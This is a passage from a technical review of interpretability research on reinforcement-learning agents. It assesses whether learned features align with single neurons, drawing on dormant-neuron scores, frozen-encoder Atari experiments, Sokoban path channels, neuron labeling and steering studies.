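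Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested this more directly in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. For each neuron in a small control policy, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the robot's state. They treated each path through a tree as a behavior, such as "recover at the right". Their main score measures how much more information the best neuron provides about a behavior than the second-best neuron. In simple control tasks, a sparsely wired recurrent network scored 0.365 and a fully connected network scored 0.301. In simulated locomotion, they scored 0.216 and 0.182.

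These differences suggest that sparse wiring helps, but the two designs also differ in other ways. The score is also partly circular, because the behaviors come from trees fitted to the neurons themselves. Rotating the layer and refitting the trees would produce a new list of behaviors, and the rotated neurons might match those about as well.

### Inactive neurons and the dormancy score

A policy can also use few neurons without any regularizer, because some of them stop responding. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that inactive neurons accumulate during training across many algorithms and environments. The standard measure is the dormancy score, which divides a neuron's average absolute activation by the average for its layer of $H$ neurons:

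$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb E\,|h_i|}{\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb E\,|h_k|}.$$

If four neurons have average sizes of 2, 1.5, 0.46 and 0.04, the layer's average is 1 and the last neuron scores 0.04. With a threshold of 0.1, it counts as dormant.

A ReLU neuron becomes inactive when an update makes its pre-activation negative in every state the agent meets. Its output is then always zero, and its incoming weights stop changing because no gradient passes through it. It can recover only if its inputs change, either because earlier layers are still learning or because the agent reaches new states.

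Neurons have many chances to fail in this way during reinforcement learning, because the training targets change as the agent improves. Sokar and colleagues isolated the effect of changing targets using image classifiers. The share of dormant neurons fell during training when the correct labels stayed the same, but rose when the labels were repeatedly shuffled, with a jump at each shuffle. Dormant neurons also appeared in reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded experience, so new data isn't the only cause. Resetting dormant neurons during training improved the agents' performance.

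Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Measure gradients, not activations!* that a small activation doesn't always mean a neuron has stopped learning. For example, a tanh neuron with an output near zero scores as dormant, although its slope is near its maximum of 1. A tanh neuron stuck at 0.99 scores as highly active, but its slope is only about 0.02.

Liu and colleagues replace the activation in the formula with the size of the loss's gradient at that neuron. In a plain ReLU network, a neuron that never fires gets zero on both scores. The scores differ in networks with residual connections, normalization or other activation functions. In one such agent, controlling a simulated dog, removing the neurons with low gradient scores did less damage than removing those with low activation scores.

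Activation and gradient measures can give very different counts of inactive neurons. In the first policy layer of a multi-agent system for drone communication, *PRIME* (2026) classified about 45 percent of neurons as inactive by activation but only about 17 percent by gradient. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) adds a third measure for multi-agent learning and finds that resets based on the other two don't fix the neurons this measure identifies.

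Both scores also change under the rescaling that leaves a ReLU policy's behavior unchanged. Shrinking a neuron's activation 100-fold in this way makes the neuron look much less active and makes its gradient 100 times larger.

### Frozen random features

The most extreme reports of inactive neurons in successful policies come from Norton, who trained PPO agents on four Atari games. Three convolutional layers turned the screen into 3,136 numbers, which passed through two layers of 64 ReLU neurons to the policy and value heads. Norton froze the convolutional layers at their random initial weights in one version and trained every layer in the other. The table gives the number of active neurons in the first 64-neuron layer, using the threshold of 0.01 described earlier.

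| Game | Frozen convolutions | Trainable convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1–11 | 58–64 |
| Breakout | 17–26 | 51–59 |
| Space Invaders | 42 | 61 |
| Freeway | 2–5 | 49–64 |

These networks were not explicitly trained to be sparse, and some of the frozen agents played very well. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent with three active neurons finished at 18.8. The low end of the range of active neuron counts in Pong is misleading, because the five agents with only one or two active neurons lost more points than they won, averaging between −0.9 and −11.5. The successful Pong agents had 3 to 11 active neurons.

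Norton first took the counts as a measure of each game's complexity. Pong has about five variables that matter (the ball's position and velocity and the height of the agent's paddle), while Space Invaders has dozens. On this view, each surviving neuron picks out a direction in the random features that matters for the task, and the rest are not needed. Pong networks with 32, 64 and 128 neurons in that layer ended with similar numbers active, from 3 to 14, which seemed to support the idea.

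If that were right, reward training would be selecting a small set of meaningful neurons. But all the information the policy gets from the screen must pass through this layer. If an agent with three active neurons uses all five variables, at least one neuron must mix several of them. The agent might instead need only a few combinations of these variables, such as how far the paddle is from where the ball will arrive. In either case, having few active neurons doesn't give each game variable its own neuron.

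The Breakout results show why the count of active neurons needs a second measure. When the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action (a setting called sticky actions), frozen agents had 17 to 25 active neurons and average participation ratios of about 10 to 14. A trainable agent had 51 active neurons but a ratio of only 3.6. Norton interprets this to mean that the frozen agents had a few fairly independent neurons, while the trainable agent had many redundant ones.

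In this comparison, the active counts come from the first 64-neuron layer, but the participation ratios come from the second. The comparison also depends on the test conditions, since the same trainable agent had a ratio of 8.9 without sticky actions, close to the frozen agents' average of 9.5. A second trainable agent also had a low ratio, 3.7, so the sticky-action result isn't necessarily a fluke. But a low ratio can arise either when many neurons copy a few quantities or when they mix those quantities.

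### Why the neurons fell silent

Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, withdrew the claim about complexity. The new explanation starts from how far a layer's inputs lie from zero compared with how much they vary:

$$\text{offset}=\frac{\text{length of the average input vector}}{\sqrt{\text{total variance of the inputs}}}.$$

Suppose two inputs both stay between 9 and 11. A ReLU neuron with weights −0.5 and 0.3 receives a weighted sum between −2.8 and −1.2, so it never fires and never learns. If the same inputs varied between −1 and 1, the sum would vary between −0.8 and 0.8, and the neuron would respond to some states. A large offset in the inputs therefore leaves many neurons either always on or always off.

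Pong has a large offset because its bright background hardly changes. Across random convolutional layers, the median offset was 27.5 for Pong, 2.9 for Breakout and 1.3 for Space Invaders. Ordering the games by offset matches their active counts as well as ordering them by complexity does.

To separate the two explanations, Norton subtracted the average screen from every Pong screen and trained again with the same six sets of random convolutional weights. The number of live neurons rose from between 3 and 6 to between 59 and 63. This count includes any neuron that switches on in at least 1 percent of screens. By the older threshold of 0.01, the new agents had 38 to 53 live neurons. Norton also shifted the outputs of the convolutional layers without changing the screens. This produced 56 to 63 live neurons when the shift lowered the offset and 2 or 3 when it raised it.

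The game was the same throughout, so the earlier count of three can't be the number of neurons that Pong requires. The six agents with more live neurons also learned much faster. All of them reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none of the agents on unaltered screens did so in 50 million. Even on unaltered screens, where few neurons stayed live, the frozen features contained the information needed to locate the ball and paddles. A linear readout could recover their positions fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99.

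These experiments don't fully isolate the offset, because changing it also changed the size of the inputs. Most comparisons used one run per set of convolutional weights. Still, the effect in Pong is far too large for the complexity explanation to be right. In Breakout, subtracting the average screen raised the number of live neurons from 9–26 to 30–37 without clearly improving scores.

Adam may also contribute. It changes each weight by about the learning rate, so if the changes for a neuron's 3,136 inputs all push its total in the same direction, the total can move a lot. With inputs of size 1 and the learning rate of 0.00025 used here, a single update could move the total by about 0.78. The limit would be 0.016 in the next layer, where each neuron has 64 inputs. In Breakout, the first layer did lose more neurons, a median of 75 percent compared with 27 percent in the next layer. Norton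 notes that another theory predicts the same pattern, so this evidence is weaker.

More live neurons don't guarantee better play. When Norton divided the first layer's learning rate by 49, between 36 and 46 neurons stayed live in Breakout, but the agents scored lower, perhaps because the layer learned too slowly.

Trainable convolutions can reduce the offset themselves. In Pong, they lowered it from 24–34 to about 0.4. The number of live neurons in the next layer first fell to 16–23, then recovered to 63 or 64. The timing suggests that the falling offset revived the neurons, though no experiment tested this directly. If it did, that would explain the large difference between frozen and trainable agents even if both assign quantities to neurons in the same way.

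### What the ablations can show

Norton also set all the active neurons to zero. Every Pong agent then scored −21, the lowest possible score, whether it had one active neuron or 64. This shows that the agent needs the layer, but it provides almost no evidence about alignment, because the layer is the only route from the screen to the action and zeroing its active neurons removes nearly the whole signal. For an agent with 64 active neurons, the test sets the entire layer to zero, which has the same effect in every rotated coordinate system.

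The test helps find policies that ignore the screen. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, constantly pressing "up" earns about 65 percent of the best score. One agent scored 21.1 with no active neurons, and for several others removing the active neurons made little difference. Counting their active neurons would have wrongly suggested that these agents used a compact code.

The same test is weaker evidence than it seems about when the code forms. Norton followed three frozen Pong agents and found that they scored −21 without their active neurons from the earliest checkpoint, at 5 million steps. Two of the agents were already scoring −21 by then, so the ablation couldn't have made them worse. The number of active neurons settled by 15 to 30 million steps, and average scores became positive 35 to 105 million steps later. Norton concluded that the network compresses its information first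 and learns to use it afterwards. Given the later experiments, a simpler reading is that many neurons died early and the agents learned slowly with those that remained.

The most relevant evidence about individual neurons comes from the Pong agent with three active neurons (42, 47 and 54). Norton measured how well each neuron's activation predicts the value estimate and how well it separates the agent's actions. The measure of separation, the Fisher ratio, compares differences in activation between actions with the variation within each action.

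| Neuron | Fisher ratio for actions | Linear $R^2$ for value |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.264 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.077 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.267 |

Neuron 54 barely separates the actions. It accounts for only about 27 percent of the variance in value, and neuron 42 accounts for just as much. Norton calls neuron 54 a value encoder, but the value column does not single it out.

A small neural network predicts value from all three neurons with an $R^2$ of 0.993, but the single-neuron figures come from linear fits. The increase from 0.267 to 0.993 therefore reflects both the two added neurons and the more flexible readout. If the three neurons were uncorrelated, a linear readout of all three would reach about 0.61. A score near 1 is also unsurprising if the target is the agent's own value estimate, because the value head receives almost all its information about the screen through these three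 neurons.

Norton describes neuron 54 as mainly supporting value estimation, while acknowledging that the value and policy heads share these neurons. Setting neuron 54 alone to zero, which is more informative than removing the whole layer, cut the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4. This is evidence against Norton's description, because removing a neuron that fed only the value head wouldn't affect play. Neuron 54 must therefore also influence the policy head.

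A neuron with a low Fisher ratio can still be important in choosing actions. Suppose an agent moves up when exactly one of two neurons is on, and down when both are on or both are off. If all four combinations are equally common, each neuron is on half the time for both actions and has a Fisher ratio of zero, even though the two together determine every move. The layer after neuron 54 could compute a rule like this.

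The drop of 12 points doesn't show what neuron 54 represents, either, because a neuron in a rotated code can matter just as much. Zero may also be an unusual value for neuron 54, in which case part of the drop would come from giving the next layer an input it rarely receives. Replacing the activation with its average would reduce that problem. Comparing all three neurons with the positions of the ball and paddles, using the same type of readout, would then show whether any single neuron in this agent represents a game variable.

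## A Sokoban agent read channel by channel

The ablations of the Pong agent did not show whether any of its neurons represents a game variable. Researchers have studied a Sokoban agent in much more detail, inspecting every channel of its recurrent layers, tracing the weights between channels, and editing channels to change the agent's moves.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of walls and floor and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's training levels have four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playable area inside a border of walls. The agent loses 0.1 points for each move, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

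The agent has three 32-channel recurrent layers, which run three times per move. The weights connecting one channel to another form a 3-by-3 grid called a kernel, so each pass through a layer carries information only one square further, apart from a pooling step that broadcasts a summary of each channel. A long route therefore takes many passes to form. The agent had no built-in search procedure or model of the rules, but according to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, it solved 99.3 percent of ordinary test levels and 76.6 percent of medium-difficulty ones after 2 billion training steps. Letting it process the opening position for six extra steps before moving raised its success on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, which suggested that it was planning.

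### From probes to single channels

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such a plan by applying linear probes to a separately trained agent of the same design, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe read only 32 numbers, the channels of one layer's memory at that square. Probes that also read the eight neighboring squares did barely better, so the agent stores its plan for each square in the memory at that square. These results don't show whether single channels or mixtures of the 32 represent the plan.

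Bush and colleagues then steered the agent by adding a probe's weight vector to its memory. They built 200 levels in which the agent had a short and a long route and another 200 in which a box did, and tried to make the agent choose the long one. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90 to 99 percent of cases for the agent's route and 56 to 81 percent for the box's, compared with 28 to 34 percent and 4 to 32 percent for random vectors of similar length. The comparison shows that the probe's direction matters, but it can't replace a random-rotation control, because a good probe should beat random vectors whether its direction lies along one channel or mixes all 32.

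The probes in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* read all three layers at once, a total of 192 numbers per square. The box probe predicted more than 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders to look for cleaner units. These turned the 32 hidden-state numbers at each square into 512 to 2,048 features, of which only 4 to 16 could be active at once. Every interpretable feature they found this way was already present in a single channel.

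They compared the three kinds of unit on four features, one for each move the agent might make next. The F1 score combines the fraction of positive predictions that are correct with the fraction of true cases that are found.

| Unit | F1 across the four moves | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 85–92 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| Autoencoder feature | 76–88 | 76.2 | 85.8 |
| Linear probe | 85–92 | 85.0 | 92.2 |

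The autoencoder features scored lower mainly because they missed cases. The feature for "left" was correct 96 percent of the time when it was active, but it found 63 percent of the left moves, while the channel found 85 percent. Allowing so few features to be active at once may have suppressed weaker signals. For properties of the current board, the two were nearly equal, with F1 scores of 97.8 for the channel that marks targets and 98.0 for the matching autoencoder feature. One channel is positive on unsolved boxes and targets and negative on solved targets, and the autoencoder represented these two cases with separate features.

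The comparison with probes is better evidence that features align with individual channels than the comparison with autoencoders, since an autoencoder might do badly just because it was hard to train. A probe can use any direction, so if the next move were represented by a mixture of channels, the probe should have beaten the best single channel, but it didn't do so by a meaningful amount.

However, the researchers trained their probes with an L1 penalty, which favors directions that use few channels. They chose the penalty's strength by F1 score on held-out data, so a much better mixture of channels would probably still have shown up. A more serious limitation is that the four features belong to the channels that feed the policy head, so the comparison covers the end of the computation and not the plan that leads to it. Bush and colleagues trained their plan probes with AdamW, whose weight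 decay doesn't favor single channels as L1 does, so measuring how widely those probes spread their weights over the 32 channels would be a fairer test.

### What the 96 channels represent

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) next inspected all 96 channels by hand instead of using probes, and sorted them into seven groups. They reported this work in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of the path-channel paper.

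| Group | What a channel marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Planned movement in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next move, local | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next move, pooled | The next move, repeated at every square | 4 |
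| Entities | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Each box-movement channel stands for one direction, and its activity marks the squares from which a box will be pushed that way. If the box-right channel is active on three squares in a row, the plan is to push a box right from each of them. Some channels mark planned moves with negative values, as expected, since the symmetry argument leaves a recurrent channel's sign arbitrary. Many channels are also shifted by a square or two relative to the board, which the researchers corrected for.

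Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. The agent needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it. The long-term box-down channel stores the later push, while the short-term box-right channel inhibits the short-term box-down channel. Once the first box has moved, this inhibition ends and the later push passes into the short-term box-down channel.

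The labels support alignment less consistently than the total suggests. At most 46 of the 96 channels have a label that names one direction, one move or one kind of object. Another 29 have labels that combine directions, although whether something will pass through a square, from any direction, may itself be a useful quantity.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the labels by predicting each channel's activity from 17 features of the board and of the agent's future moves. The predictions correlated with the activity of box-movement channels at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the current board alone. This is good evidence that these channels hold a plan. But the correlation was 0.48 for the combined channels and 0.40 for the channels with no label, so those two groups don't look very different. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because a linear model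 of yes-or-no features can't capture how a plan gradually strengthens.

### How the channels build a path

Let $r_x$ be the activity of a box-right channel at square $x$, and $d_x$ the activity of a box-down channel there. The square to the right is $x+1$. Leaving out the gates, and showing only one kind of turn, the agent updates its plan roughly like this:

$$r_x\leftarrow \kappa\,r_x+\alpha\,r_{x-1}+\beta\,r_{x+1}+\tau\,d_{x+1}-\gamma\,d_x.$$

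The $\kappa$ term keeps the current value. The $\alpha$ term extends a path forward, since a box pushed right from $x-1$ arrives at $x$ and can continue. The $\beta$ term extends a path backward from a square the box needs to reach. The $\tau$ term adds a turn, because a box that must go down from $x+1$ can reach that square by going right from $x$. The $\gamma$ term makes directions at the same square compete.

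Taufeeque and colleagues followed one path through a 20-by-20 level. The encoder started activity at the box and at the target, and the kernels extended it from both ends. The part growing backward from the target reached a fork, where it could continue straight up, through squares where the agent would push the box down, or turn left, through squares where the agent would push it right. The weights for going straight are much larger than those for turning, so the box-down channel dominated and suppressed the box-right channel.

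That route went up to a wall, turned, and ran into another wall, where the box-right channel became strongly negative. The kernels that spread positive values along a path also spread negative ones, so the negative value traveled back toward the fork and weakened the box-down activity there. The box-right alternative then recovered, and the new route joined the one growing from the box.

To test this account, the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, and the agent's plan then ran through the wall. They also tried the same edit in 512 levels, in cases where a planned square had lost more than half its activity next to a square with a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 percent for short-term ones. They attribute the difference to other uses of negative values in the short-term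 channels, including the competition between directions.

That competition can turn a small difference in activity into a choice of one direction. By the end of training, a short-term box channel's average weight was about 0.5 on itself and about −0.2 on the other directions. Suppose the box-down activity at a square is 0.52 and the box-right activity is 0.48. Using only the $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ terms, the difference between them, as a fraction of their sum, grows by a factor of $0.7/0.3\approx2.3$ with each update, and the weaker activity becomes negative after four updates. The real gates change these numbers but not the principle. In a level with two equally good routes, the agent normally settled on one within two moves. After the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

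This last test is more relevant to alignment than the probe results, because the researchers used the channel labels to choose which weights to remove. If the two directions had been spread over all 32 channels, removing those weights would probably have damaged the plan in a less specific way. But the test used only one purpose-built level.

### Disabling and steering the channels

To find which channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored activity of a group of channels with what the network would compute from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty state. This kept information about the recent board but removed whatever the channels had accumulated over earlier moves.

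| Channels without long-term memory | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random selection makes the comparison fair, because disabling 59 channels would probably do more damage than disabling 37, regardless of what they held. With equal numbers of channels disabled, losing the path channels' memory was about four times as harmful.

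A channel can be important even if the drop here is small. The pooled next-move channels are among the 37 others, and they control the agent's moves almost completely. The agent recomputes them at every step, so they need to store little between steps. The researchers' informal notes also describe an entity channel whose ablation changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels.

Like zeroing a whole layer of the Pong agents, this experiment tests channels as a group, so rotating the path channels among themselves within each layer would not change the result. It shows that the plan's memory lies mostly within the space of these 59 channels, but it can't show that any one of them is a natural unit.

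Steering gives more specific evidence. The researchers recorded 10,000 moves and edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move. They compared the results with those of the earlier probes.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-move channels | 99.7% |
| Local next-move channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
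| Box probe direction | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe direction | 20.7% |

The pooled next-move channels are the strongest evidence for treating single channels as units. Each move has its own channel, which predicts that move about as well as a probe with access to every channel, and editing these channels almost always changes what the agent does. The network's design may encourage this, because part of the pooling step takes the highest value in each channel separately and so treats a single channel differently from a mixture of channels.

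For box movement, the advantage over the probe is less convincing. The uncertainty ranges overlap, at 84.2 to 88.4 percent for the channels and 80.0 to 85.0 percent for the probe. The probe's score also counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, and its average over all three was only 49.3 percent. More importantly, the box-movement edit changes a hand-picked set of channels together, so it moves along a mixed direction rather than editing one neuron. The comparison therefore shows that a direction chosen from the labels steers at least as well as one fitted to data.

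The gap for agent movement, 53.2 against 20.7 percent, is much too large for such doubts. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes gave weight to channels that were correlated with the plan but didn't cause the moves. That seems plausible, since training a probe puts weight on any channel that helps prediction. The two edits also differ in size and method, which may explain some of the gap.

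### When the unit is a group of channels

Twenty channels plan box movements: three for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. Taufeeque and colleagues say each direction has multiple channels because copies in several layers let a path grow by several squares per move, and separate channels for the near and distant future let two plans cross the same square.

Neither reason fully explains why the second layer has two short-term box-down channels. The label "box down" would fit their sum as well as it fits either one, so we can't tell from the label whether the two channels are the natural axes or whether some rotation of them would serve equally well. An analyst who disabled only one channel might also see little change and wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

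The weights also suggest that the natural units are groups of channels. The clean kernels that extend a path forward and backward are averages over many pairs of channels, and most of the individual kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues plotted between box-down channels did not show the clean pattern. The mechanism is easier to see in the group, perhaps because each channel does only part of the computation.

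Every term in the update formula is linear, so a rotated code could extend, turn and inhibit paths just as well, with the kernels absorbing the rotation. Only the gates and the pooling step privilege individual channels, so they might explain why the directions still keep to separate ones. The forget gate, used earlier to show why an LSTM's channels are privileged, contributes little here. Replacing it with its average lowered the agent's solve rate by only 2.7 percent, but doing the same to any other gate left the agent unable to solve a single level. If the architecture keeps the plan aligned with the channels, the gates that write and output information are the more likely reason.

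Even in this agent, some quantities have no channel of their own. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a probe that read a whole layer predicted the value head's output with an $R^2$ of at least 0.977, while probes that read one square at a time reached only 0.41 to 0.79. Averaging each channel over the board closed almost all of the gap. The researchers think the probe was in effect counting the squares the agent planned to step on. An agent can therefore represent its plan in individual channels while its value estimate exists only as a total over many neurons.

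The convolutional design also makes this agent easier to interpret than most, because one label covers all 100 neurons in a channel and each neuron's position corresponds to a square on the board. A fully connected policy has neither advantage. Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed only this architecture and only Sokoban, and they warn that transformers or ordinary recurrent networks might learn a different algorithm.

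The findings seem fairly stable across agents of that design. The researchers trained four more agents from different random starts and labeled their channels automatically. A channel received a label if its activity, under some shift and sign, separated squares with a given future move from squares without it at an AUC above 0.95. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen square with the move scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it.) The new agents had 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels. All four developed kernels that extend paths, and most showed clear competition between directions.

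The automatic labels only partly agree with the manual ones. On the original agent, the method identified box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7 percent, and it counted 31 box channels, compared with the 20 that researchers had found by hand. Some of the extra ones may be combined channels that happen to predict one direction well.

Taufeeque and colleagues do not report a random-rotation control, and the replication doesn't substitute for one. If the plan were so prominent that many mixtures of channels could predict it, channels with AUCs above 0.95 would turn up in all five agents even if the axes were arbitrary. The automatic method would make the control easy to run. For each layer, an analyst could mix the 32 channels with one random rotation, applied identically at every square, and count how many mixtures reach an AUC of 0.95. Few probably would, because a random mixture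 usually combines all four directions. The difference between that count and the count for the original channels would show how much of the plan's readability comes from the channel axes.

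## Single units and learned directions in other trained agents

The Sokoban researchers compared single channels with probes and autoencoder features in the same network. Most studies of other agents test only neurons or only learned directions and report how well they work. Both approaches have found units that people can name and use, so success with one is little evidence about whether features align with individual neurons unless someone also tests the other on the same layer.

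### Labeling and stimulating single neurons

In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) describe single neurons with logical formulas. They trained agents to play Blackjack and LunarLander, a simulation of landing a small craft on a pad. Both agents are deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. The networks have three fully connected layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and the formulas describe neurons in the last hidden layer.

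The formulas combine yes-or-no statements about the game. For LunarLander, a program splits each of six continuous quantities, such as height or sideways speed, into four intervals. It places the boundaries where the agent's own estimate of future reward changes most. Each interval gives one statement, and each leg's contact with the ground gives another, for 26 in all. For each neuron, a search joins statements with "and", "or" and "not", keeps the ten best formulas after every round, and stops at a length of five. It scores a formula by its Jaccard overlap with the neuron:

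$$J=\frac{\text{number of states where the neuron fires and the formula is true}}{\text{number of states where the neuron fires or the formula is true}}.$$

In Blackjack, neuron 28 matches a player's total of 17 to 21 with an overlap of 0.92. Its weight is 0.37 for sticking and 0.16 for taking another card, so it raises the estimates for both actions, but raises the one for sticking more. In LunarLander, neuron 19 matches "both legs are on the ground" with an overlap of 0.98.

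A neuron that is nearly always on can also get a high overlap. If it fires in 95 percent of states, a formula that is true in every state scores 0.95, even though it doesn't distinguish one state from another. This may affect LunarLander's neuron 41, which scores 0.999. Jiang and colleagues interpret it as a detector of high altitude or high speed. But its formula is also true whenever the right leg is off the ground and the sideways speed is between −0.34 and 0.48, as when the craft hovers motionless above the pad. Those conditions probably hold for much of an ordinary flight, so the score means little unless we know how often the neuron fires.

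The search is also flexible enough to find good formulas for some mixtures of neurons. Suppose one Blackjack neuron fires at totals of 17 to 21 and another at 4 to 10, and we rotate the pair by 45 degrees. The new units are the difference and the sum of the original two, each divided by $\sqrt2$. The difference is positive only when the total is 17 to 21, so the first neuron's formula still overlaps with it perfectly. The sum is positive for both ranges, and the formula "not 11 to 15" is wrong only at 16. If all 18 totals were equally common, its overlap would be 12/13, or 0.92.

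Mixtures of all 64 neurons would probably be harder to describe, but Jiang and colleagues report no such comparison. A fair comparison would rotate the inputs to the ReLU, as in the sparsity control described earlier, and then run the same search.

To test whether the neurons cause the agent's choices, the researchers changed the state of the game. LunarLander's neuron 5 responds mainly when the craft is to the right of the pad. Changing the craft's horizontal position from 0.27 to −0.24 switched the neuron off, and the agent changed from the left engine to the main engine. In Blackjack, changing the player's total from 20 to 14 switched off neuron 28, and the agent took a card instead of sticking. But these changes affect every neuron that depends on the craft's position or the player's total, so they can't show that neuron 5 or neuron 28 made the difference. Any competent Blackjack agent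 would stick at 20 and take a card at 14, however it stores the total. Patching would isolate neuron 28's effect by leaving the total at 20 and giving the neuron the value it has at 14.

The choice of network also favored neurons. Among networks that solved the task, average overlap fell steadily as layers got wider, and Jiang and colleagues analyzed the 64-neuron version partly for this reason.

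An older method overwrites neuron activations directly. Li, Peng and colleagues described it in 2022 in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, drawing on primate experiments in which electrical stimulation of the motor cortex produces movements. They recorded every neuron of a trained agent for five episodes, along with movement attributes such as speed and turning rate. They converted each recording into a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency in successive time windows, and matched each attribute to the neuron with the most similar spectrogram. A neuron can therefore match speed even if its activation rises slightly earlier or later. The lag between the two signals determines whether to raise or lower the neuron's activation, and a person usually sets the size of the change by trial and error.

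A person could make a two-legged robot crouch, jump or do a backflip by pressing keys that stimulated the chosen neurons, although its training had rewarded only moving forward. In a driving simulator, a policy with two layers of 256 tanh neurons completed 75 percent of difficult new routes by itself and 95 percent when a person stimulated its neurons for an average of fewer than three steps per route. With the same help, a version with ReLU neurons completed 88 percent and a version with six hidden layers completed 90 percent.

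The person decided when to swerve or brake, so these figures show that the neurons are useful controls, but not that any neuron is dedicated to speed. In a layer of 256 neurons, a randomly oriented direction typically has a largest weight of about 0.19. Changing that neuron's activation by 5 units moves the layer's activity nearly 1 unit along the direction, but also causes unwanted changes along other directions. Stimulating single neurons could therefore work even if the layer encoded every quantity along a direction spread across many neurons. The backflip required at least three neurons, matched to height, pitch and knee force, and sometimes another to cancel an unwanted roll. The roll might come from the robot's mechanics or from neurons that mix several quantities. Stimulating fitted directions with the same strength would help to distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues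 compared their neurons only with other ways of controlling the robot or car. If the layer were rotated, their procedure would have to choose new neurons, and the person might still be able to steer with them.

### Channels that mark goals and objects

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with PPO to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

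About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map. Mini and colleagues inspected these maps by eye and found 11 that mark the cheese's position. They replaced the activations of all 11 with those from another maze and measured the effect at the square where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move changed in 40 percent of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent, so the channels influence the agent mostly through the position of the cheese.

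Editing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to redirect the agent. Setting one position in channel 55 to 5.5 made it walk toward the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this effect with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead directly to a target square. It averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. For a ten-step path, these averages correspond to chances of about 1.3 and 2.6 percent of taking the direct route throughout, so editing all 11 channels roughly doubles the chance.

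Mini and colleagues tuned the size of both edits for the best effect and settled on 5.5 for channel 55 alone and 1.0 for each of the 11 channels. The 11-channel edit steers better even though it is the shorter vector, with a length of $\sqrt{11}\approx3.3$. A direction that mixes channels is therefore the more efficient control, though channel 55 alone achieves much of the same effect.

Mini and colleagues call the representation redundant because 11 channels track the same thing. The network could also be described as storing one quantity along a direction that mixes those 11 channels. Rotating the channels among themselves could gather their shared signal into a single new channel. As with the group tests on the Sokoban agent, this wouldn't change the patching result, but it would change the result for channel 55. The architecture gives some reason to prefer the original channels, because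 in the usual version of this design the next block applies a ReLU to each channel separately. The layer is still a running sum, however, like a transformer's residual stream.

The same researchers also steered the agent without choosing any channels. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The vector covers all 128 channels, so the share of its squared length in the 11 chosen channels would show how concentrated the signal is. Those 11 can't be the whole mechanism, because moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any edit to them.

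Researchers who analyzed a CoinRun agent in 2020 let an algorithm choose the combinations of channels. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent avoids saws and enemies on its way to a coin. The agent had five convolutional layers and learned through PPO, and the analysis focused on the third layer, which has 32 channels. The researchers wanted a few features that a person could follow through a whole game, each in its own color. They used nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximates a table $A$ as

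$$A\approx WH,$$

where every entry of $W$ and $H$ is zero or positive. $A$ has a column for each channel and a row for each position in each recorded screen. Each row of $H$ is a combination of channels, and $W$ gives the strength of each combination at each position.

The factorization picked out more important features when the researchers applied it to attributions instead of activations. An attribution estimates how much a channel's activity contributed to the agent's prediction of success, so channels that respond strongly but barely affect that prediction get little weight. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers separated the positive and negative parts before factorizing.

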